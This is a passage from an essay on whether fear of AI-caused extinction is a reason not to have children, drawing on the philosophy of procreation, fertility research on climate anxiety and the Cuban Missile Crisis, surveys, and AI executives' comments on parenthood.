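The usual reply is that the man with the broken arm already had a life, which the falling gold interrupted. Before conception there is no one whose life the parents could interrupt or whose permission they could ask. One of Wise's readers said that birth can't be consensual, that much of parenting isn't either, and that all a parent can do is apologise. Shiffrin thought having children was morally riskier than most people suppose and wanted parents to bear more responsibility for the harms that come with it, but she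 did not conclude that it is always wrong.

In *When is Birth Unfair to the Child?*, Steinbock and McClamrock (1994) considered children who would have serious diseases and disabilities. They argued that a life is very rarely so bad that the child could count existence itself as an injury. But they didn't think parents may have a child whenever its life would be better than never existing, and they proposed a stricter principle of parental responsibility. It isn't obvious how this principle applies to the risk from AI, because parents might be able to give a child everything it needs for a good childhood and still be unable to affect whether it survives to adulthood.

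### Whether a happy childhood needs a future

Yoreth wrote on LessWrong that the thought of a short, happy life was not reassuring, because the joy of childhood seemed "inextricable from a sense of hope for the future". Yoreth feared that without that future, the happiness would be false and meaningless.

Most of the people who replied remembered childhood differently. The parent of a toddler recalled enjoying books and games without thinking about what came later. Someone else had known in the abstract that they would grow up but never really believed it, and as a child had found fun reason enough to do something. The pessimistic forecaster from Yudkowsky's institute was almost offended on children's behalf and objected to treating a child's everyday life as worth less than an adult's. Another parent pointed out that every child eventually dies, and argued that any idea of meaning that forbids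 people to celebrate a child's happiness needs replacing.

These are adults' memories, and the people who had them grew up expecting a future, whether they thought about it or not. In *The Afterlife*, the philosopher Samuel Scheffler (2012) argues that this kind of background confidence matters a great deal in people's lives. He asks his audience to imagine that they will live a normal lifespan, but that an asteroid will destroy the earth thirty days after they die. He expects that almost nobody would be indifferent, even though the asteroid wouldn't shorten their own lives, and that much of what they do would seem less worth doing. Cancer research is his clearest case, because a cure may be decades away and its value lies in the many people it would help over a long time. He isn't sure whether artists and historians would carry on.

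Scheffler's list also includes having children. He thinks people would probably be less keen to have them if the children were to die within thirty days of their parents' deaths. Yet a parent who dies at 80 might have a 50-year-old child, so many of these children would live five times as long as the child in the worked example. If Scheffler is right, people are put off by the thought that nothing will come after their children's lives, as well as by how short those lives would be.

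Scheffler makes a similar prediction about a world in which nobody dies early but humanity has become infertile, as in P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*. *After the Meteor Strike*, a review of his book in the London Review of Books, describes the expected result as a general draining of meaning from life. In the novel, even food, sex, art and nature lose their appeal, according to a lecture handout from MIT OpenCourseWare. But the novel is only James's guess about how people would react, and Scheffler concedes that his own conjectures about the asteroid can't be verified. Harry Frankfurt and Susan Wolf, who commented on his lectures, doubted that so much would lose its value. Frankfurt thought people would still care about whatever they value for its own sake, which includes far more than comfort and pleasure. A life might also contain enough other worthwhile things to be as good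 overall, even though the person living it was right to mourn the missing future.

Scheffler expects the prospect of extinction to affect personal comfort and pleasure least, and these make up most of a small child's day. A fifteen-year-old choosing what to study relies at least a little on humanity surviving, as does a parent who thinks of bringing up a child as preparing an adult, but a three-year-old playing in a sandpit does not. So his argument applies little to the early years and becomes stronger as the child grows old enough to make plans and understand the news. That is awkward for parents who expect extinction in ten or fifteen years, because their child would reach that age at about the same time.

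Scheffler's asteroid is also certain to hit, while most people who fear AI think it might not kill everyone. A teenager who thinks there is a 10% chance of extinction still has good reason to study for a career. At 90%, that reason is much weaker, though the teenager might still enjoy the subject.

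## What such fears do to births, and what the choice tells others

People were hesitating to have children because of climate change long before many worried about AI, so researchers have had time to check whether those who hesitate have fewer children. Their findings apply to fears about AI only to the extent that the two fears are alike.

### Climate change and AI as reasons to hesitate

Someone worried about the climate may fear both for the child and about the emissions the child will add. Powdthavee, Oswald and Lockwood (2024), in *Are environmental concerns deterring people from having children?*, cite an estimate that each child adds about 9,400 tonnes of carbon dioxide to an average American woman's "carbon legacy", 5.7 times what she emits in her own lifetime. By another estimate, having one fewer child saves 58.6 tonnes a year, while living without a car saves 2.4. AI gives people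 no similar reason to avoid having children, because one more baby doesn't bring superintelligence closer or make it harder to align, except by taking up time a parent would have spent working on alignment.

Even when the threat is climate change, people seem to worry more about how their children would fare than about the carbon footprint of having them. In a 2020 survey of 607 Americans aged 27 to 45, about 60% were very or extremely concerned about the carbon footprint, and 96% about how their own children, real or hypothetical, would fare. Percentages that high suggest that the survey mostly reached people who were already alarmed. Still, fear for the child, which AI also raises, was the more common worry.

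The expected harm also differs. Climate damage builds up over decades, so a child may face the worst of it after the parents have died. It also hits some places much harder than others, so parents with money can move. The AI catastrophe that most people on LessWrong had in mind would be sudden and would kill parents and children together, wherever they lived. Slower harms from AI, such as decades of mass unemployment, would be more like climate change.

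In *Is the AI timeline too short to have children*, one person who answered Yoreth thought AI was the scarier danger but saw "the same emotional dynamic" behind both kinds of hesitancy. On this view, people decide against children because the world seems frightening and out of control, and the child's interests have little to do with it. Their estimate of the danger could still be right. If the view is correct, we would expect people who name one danger to usually name others too, and gloomy people to have fewer children whatever they believe about any particular danger.

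### What people give as their reasons

People who name one danger do usually name others. In 2023, 47% of childless American adults under 50 told the Pew Research Center that they were unlikely ever to have children, up ten points from 2018, according to Axios' *Why more U.S. adults are choosing not to have kids* (2024). For a report published in 2024, Pew gave 770 such people a list of ten possible reasons, and 26% called the environment a major one. In a reanalysis of the answers, Cohen (2026), in *Most Americans who aren't having children don't want to*, found that 93% of that group also blamed the state of the world in other respects. He merged the overlapping reasons and counted how often people gave each one alone:

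| Major reason for having no children | Gave it | Gave only it |
|---|---|---|
| Don't want them, don't like them or prefer to focus on other things | 67% | 14.5% |
| The environment or the state of the world | 40% | 1.3% |
| Can't afford a child | 35.8% | under 1% |

The 1.3% is about ten people. Of those who blamed the environment or the state of the world, 82% also didn't want children, didn't like them or wanted other things more, so a safer world would probably have changed few of their minds. By contrast, about half of those who cited infertility or other medical problems gave no other major reason.

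Pew's ten options did not include AI, so anyone afraid of it could only have chosen "the state of the world", along with people thinking of wars or politics. Cohen also warns that these are reasons for having no children, which may differ from reasons for having one instead of two or three. He attributes most of the fall in births to smaller families. The parent in Yoreth's thread who stopped at one child because of AI would not have appeared in these figures.

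In July 2026 the UN's reproductive health agency, UNFPA, published a survey of more than 108,000 internet users aged 18 to 39 in 73 countries and territories. Respondents named a lack of financial security, stable work and housing as the biggest obstacles to partnership and parenthood, according to UN News' *Young people value partnership and parenthood but barriers block their dreams* (2026). Among childless people aged 35 to 39, 79% of men and 72% of women still wanted to become parents. The agency's smaller 2025 survey of 14,000 adults did find fear of the future, alongside cost and insecure work, according to Space Daily's *A UN survey of 14,000 adults* (2026). One in five of those adults expected to have fewer children than they wanted.

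UNFPA describes people who want children but face obstacles, while Cohen found that most don't want them, largely because the two surveyed different groups. Cohen studied Americans who had no children and expected none, whereas most of UNFPA's respondents were already parents. In Britain, YouGov's *The expense of having children is the most common main reason* found that only 28% of childless people aged 18 to 40 had definitely decided against children, and 45% definitely wanted them.

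### Whether worried people have fewer children

Someone who tells a pollster that the future is frightening may still have a baby two years later. Liz Black, the writer near Philadelphia, hesitated over climate change and then had her son. To study births rather than stated intentions, Powdthavee and colleagues followed 1,972 childless British adults for six years, starting in 2012–14. At the start, participants reported habits such as switching off lights, taking public transport and flying less. They also gave their opinions on climate change, including whether a major environmental disaster was coming soon.

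About 24% had a first child within the six years. After adjusting for age, income, marriage, health and several other factors, the chance was 2.5 percentage points lower for people whose habits were one standard deviation greener than average. It was about 19% for those two standard deviations greener than average, compared with 29% for those two standard deviations less green. That comparison drew most of the attention, but there were only 35 people in the greener group and 23 in the other.

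Opinions about climate change had no statistically significant effect. This result is more relevant to AI than the one about habits, because people who fear AI have an opinion about the future but seldom have anything like a green lifestyle. Opinions could still lower birth rates, since the margin of error allows for an effect about as large as the one for habits. The link with habits may not come from fear, because people who live greenly may also value independence more and want fewer children for that reason.

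The same data can be used to check the claim that general gloom puts people off having children. In a second analysis, of 6,747 people, those who always felt optimistic about the future had first children at a rate about 35% higher than those who never did, though chance could explain the gap. People who were more satisfied with their lives also had children sooner. But people with more symptoms of mental distress had children slightly sooner too, which is the opposite of what the claim predicts. All of this is weak evidence, because the researchers included these measures only as controls. Overall, the idea of a shared emotional response fits the reasons people give for staying childless better than it fits who has children.

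Other evidence is also mixed. Gordon (2021) asked about 300 young British adults how many children they would ideally have and when, and found no clear link with their beliefs about climate change, which the study treated as a threat to humanity's existence. A 2022 study of American adolescents found that those who wanted the government to deal with environmental problems hoped for fewer children, mainly because fewer of them wanted large families. Peters, Striessnig and colleagues (2025) point out that having a child could also change how much a parent worries, and that few studies last long enough to tell whether it does. Any single worry is also only one of many influences on whether people have children. *Births are difficult to predict* (2026) reports that births are hard to forecast even with rich surveys and the official records of a whole population.

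### Births during the Cuban Missile Crisis

Nuclear war resembles the feared AI catastrophe more closely than climate change does, because it could kill parents and children within hours. Raschky and Wang (2012), in *Reproductive Behaviour at the End of the World*, studied American births after the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962. They compared changes in births in states near Cuba or many military bases, where people were in more danger of sudden death, with changes in other states.

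On average the crisis had no effect on births, according to excerpts in the Dupuy Institute's *We Will Bury You, Part Dva* (2018). But births rose in states with more bases relative to other states, and a gap also opened between states near Cuba and states far from it. In the 2012 version of their paper, Raschky and Wang described this gap as a rise in births in the nearer states, and suggested that people who might die at any moment stop caring much about the future. The later journal version, *Reproductive behaviour at the end of the world*, describes it as a fall in the distant states, and adds that people have fewer children when they expect to live through the aftermath of a catastrophe.

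If that is right, fear of a quick death from AI might not reduce births, while fear of a ruined world would. But the comparison between states mainly shows that births in the two groups diverged, and it is harder to tell which group changed. The explanation about living through the aftermath holds only if births really fell in the distant states. The crisis also lasted only 13 days, and couples who conceived during it may have been seeking comfort, which is very different from deciding whether to start a family under a threat that could last ten years or more.

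Births have risen after some other disasters and fallen after others. Researchers found that they rose in Oklahoma County after the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing and in New York after Pearl Harbor, but fell after hurricanes and severe storm warnings. The nuclear threat, which lasted longer, coincided with the baby boom. The New Republic's *What Climate Change Is Doing to Our Sex Lives* gives 76.4 million American births for 1946 to 1964, about 4.0 million a year, compared with about 2.5 million a year from 1935 to 1945. So a society can fear annihilation and still have many babies. But Americans were also recovering from a depression and a world war, and nobody knows how many children they would have had without the nuclear threat.

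### What nobody has measured about AI

Nobody appears to have published a survey on whether fear of extinction by AI changes people's plans for children, or a study of its effect on births. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, 73% of Americans were concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival. Shammas's interviews with parents that month show how the fear feels, but not how many people it has put off having children. Even a large effect of September's warnings could not appear in birth records before about June 2027.

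The climate research suggests that the kind of concern most of those 73% feel will make little difference to births. People who expect to die within five years might behave very differently, and some on LessWrong have decided against a first or second child. No study has followed people like them, and they are probably too few to affect national birth rates.

Research on AI and births has so far dealt with things other than fear of extinction, mostly jobs. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), based on a June survey, reports that young adults are worried about AI taking jobs. The Washington Examiner opinion article *AI anxiety is undermining families* (2026) argues that such insecurity puts people off having a family. Adserà, in *Artificial intelligence and fertility*, expects AI to affect births through pay, employment and fertility medicine,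 and to widen the differences between social groups. The closest to a measurement is *Robots Jobs and Optimal Fertility Timing*, a study of industrial robots in European regions. Robots had no significant overall effect on the average age at first birth, but people had children later in regions with many mid-skilled workers and earlier where low- and high-skilled workers were concentrated.

A couple who delay having a baby because one of them may lose a job to AI expect a future in which people still need jobs. If births fall over the next few years, the fall alone won't show whether people feared unemployment or extinction.

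### Whether a baby contradicts a forecast

When someone who warns of extinction has a baby, the birth is weak evidence that they don't believe the warning. It would be strong evidence only if people who believe the warning were much less likely to have children than people who don't. In the British study, a birth is weak evidence even for telling the most committed environmentalists from the least concerned people, whose chances of having a baby within six years were 19% and 29%. If an observer thinks a childless acquaintance is equally likely to belong to either group, and the acquaintance has a baby within six years, the chance that he or she is a committed environmentalist falls from 50% to about 40%. If there is no baby, it rises to about 53%.

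The size of that gap is unknown for AI, but there are good reasons to think many believers have children. Some think a short, happy life is worth starting, and others give a normal future a decent chance. The pessimistic forecaster from Yudkowsky's institute had a child while expecting the worst. In the trailer for a 2026 documentary, Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology talks about people who work on AI risk and "don't expect their children to make it to high school" (CCStartup, 2026). His remark is second-hand and he names nobody, but such parents plainly aren't showing confidence in the future by having children. Many may also have had them before they came to expect disaster so soon.

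Having a baby would be much stronger evidence that someone didn't believe their own claims if they had said they were sure everyone would die within two years and that it would be cruel to create a child in those circumstances. Few people in the debate have said both. Even knowing exactly what a forecaster believes would only add one more guess to the published p(doom) estimates.

Choices not to have children can mislead people in a similar way, because fear can spread through online communities. If ten friends stay childless partly because they see each other doing so, a newcomer who treats their choices as ten separate judgments about AI is counting some of the same fear several times.

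### What AI leaders say about having children

*I Have This Baby on the Way. Are We Doomed?* (Ostrovsky, 2026) describes how the director Daniel Roher learned that he was going to be a father at about the time he began a film about AI. In the resulting documentary, *The AI Doc*, he asked the heads of the leading AI companies about having a child now. A Business Insider article of 30 March 2026 brought their answers to a wider audience. "I think it's a great time to have a kid," said Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, as quoted in English in Briefly's *The AI industry's biggest names have thoughts*. She expected to have another child. Sam Altman of OpenAI found the prospect of parenthood exciting and overwhelming, and was not worried about children growing up in a world with AI.

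Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also thought having children was a wonderful idea, according to Lee's summary of the article for the Korean outlet DigitalToday. Dario Amodei was more hesitant. He said there was too much uncertainty and that people should do whatever they would have done anyway, but admitted this wasn't a satisfying answer. His answer is close to Mowshowitz's advice to plan for a normal future, and fits Amodei's own 10–25% estimate of a catastrophic outcome.

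None of these answers is good evidence that the risk is small. An executive who said on camera that this was a bad time to have a baby would be telling customers and regulators that the company's product endangers children. So executives would probably say yes in public whatever they privately thought. Ostrovsky writes that the chief executives spend most of their screen time reciting talking points, and Roher did not expect Altman to be "derailed by saying something stupid to some schmuck."

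Altman's words also apparently date from before his son's birth in February 2025 (Fortune, 2025), since he talked about reading books on how to raise a child and hoping to do a good job. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs warn AI could threaten humanity without safeguards* (Compton and Lachter, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Altman and Dario Amodei urged world leaders to cooperate on governing AI and warned that it could outpace humanity's ability to control it. The two statements don't necessarily conflict, because a father can be relaxed about his son growing up around AI systems that work properly and still think that a future system might kill everyone.

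Having a child is a greater commitment than giving an interview, but it doesn't prove that these executives think AI is safe. They are also committed to building a technology that they call potentially catastrophic, as Umoh (2026) points out in *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous*, and that doesn't prove they think it is safe either. They are also rich. One person told Yoreth that having children was probably all right for anyone who could expect to own several properties, since money would protect the children from the worst of what was coming. Money can protect a child from mass unemployment but not from extinction, so billionaires' decisions to have children may show only that they aren't worried about unemployment.

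### Childlessness as a badge of dedication

Within effective altruism, the danger is that people will read a choice about children as a sign of character. Wise fears they will see childlessness as a sign of dedication. It would be a poor sign, because someone who never wanted children gives up nothing by not having them. Two-thirds of the childless Americans in Cohen's figures gave not wanting or liking children, or preferring other things, as a major reason. An outsider can't tell such a person from someone who is infertile or who badly wanted a family and gave it up for the work. Even a real sacrifice would show how much the person cares about the risk, not how large the risk is.

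In 2022 one effective altruist argued that the norm could also harm the movement. If members had to be childless to count as good ones, many talented people would stay away, and outsiders would come to see effective altruists as people who think they are too important or too busy to have children. The writer listed prominent members with children to show that a person could be both, and hoped that visible, happy families might attract people to the movement, as the writer believed they do for Mormonism. One reader doubted the comparison because Mormonism also grows through a high birth rate and extensive missionary work. Another reader said they had not noticed any hostility to children in the movement for years.

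These are a few people's impressions, and nobody knows how often members disapprove of parents. A community full of students will have few babies whatever its norms. One mother, the only student in her graduate department with a child, thought effective altruists underrated parenthood mainly because they hardly ever met children. She suggested that more effective altruists babysit.
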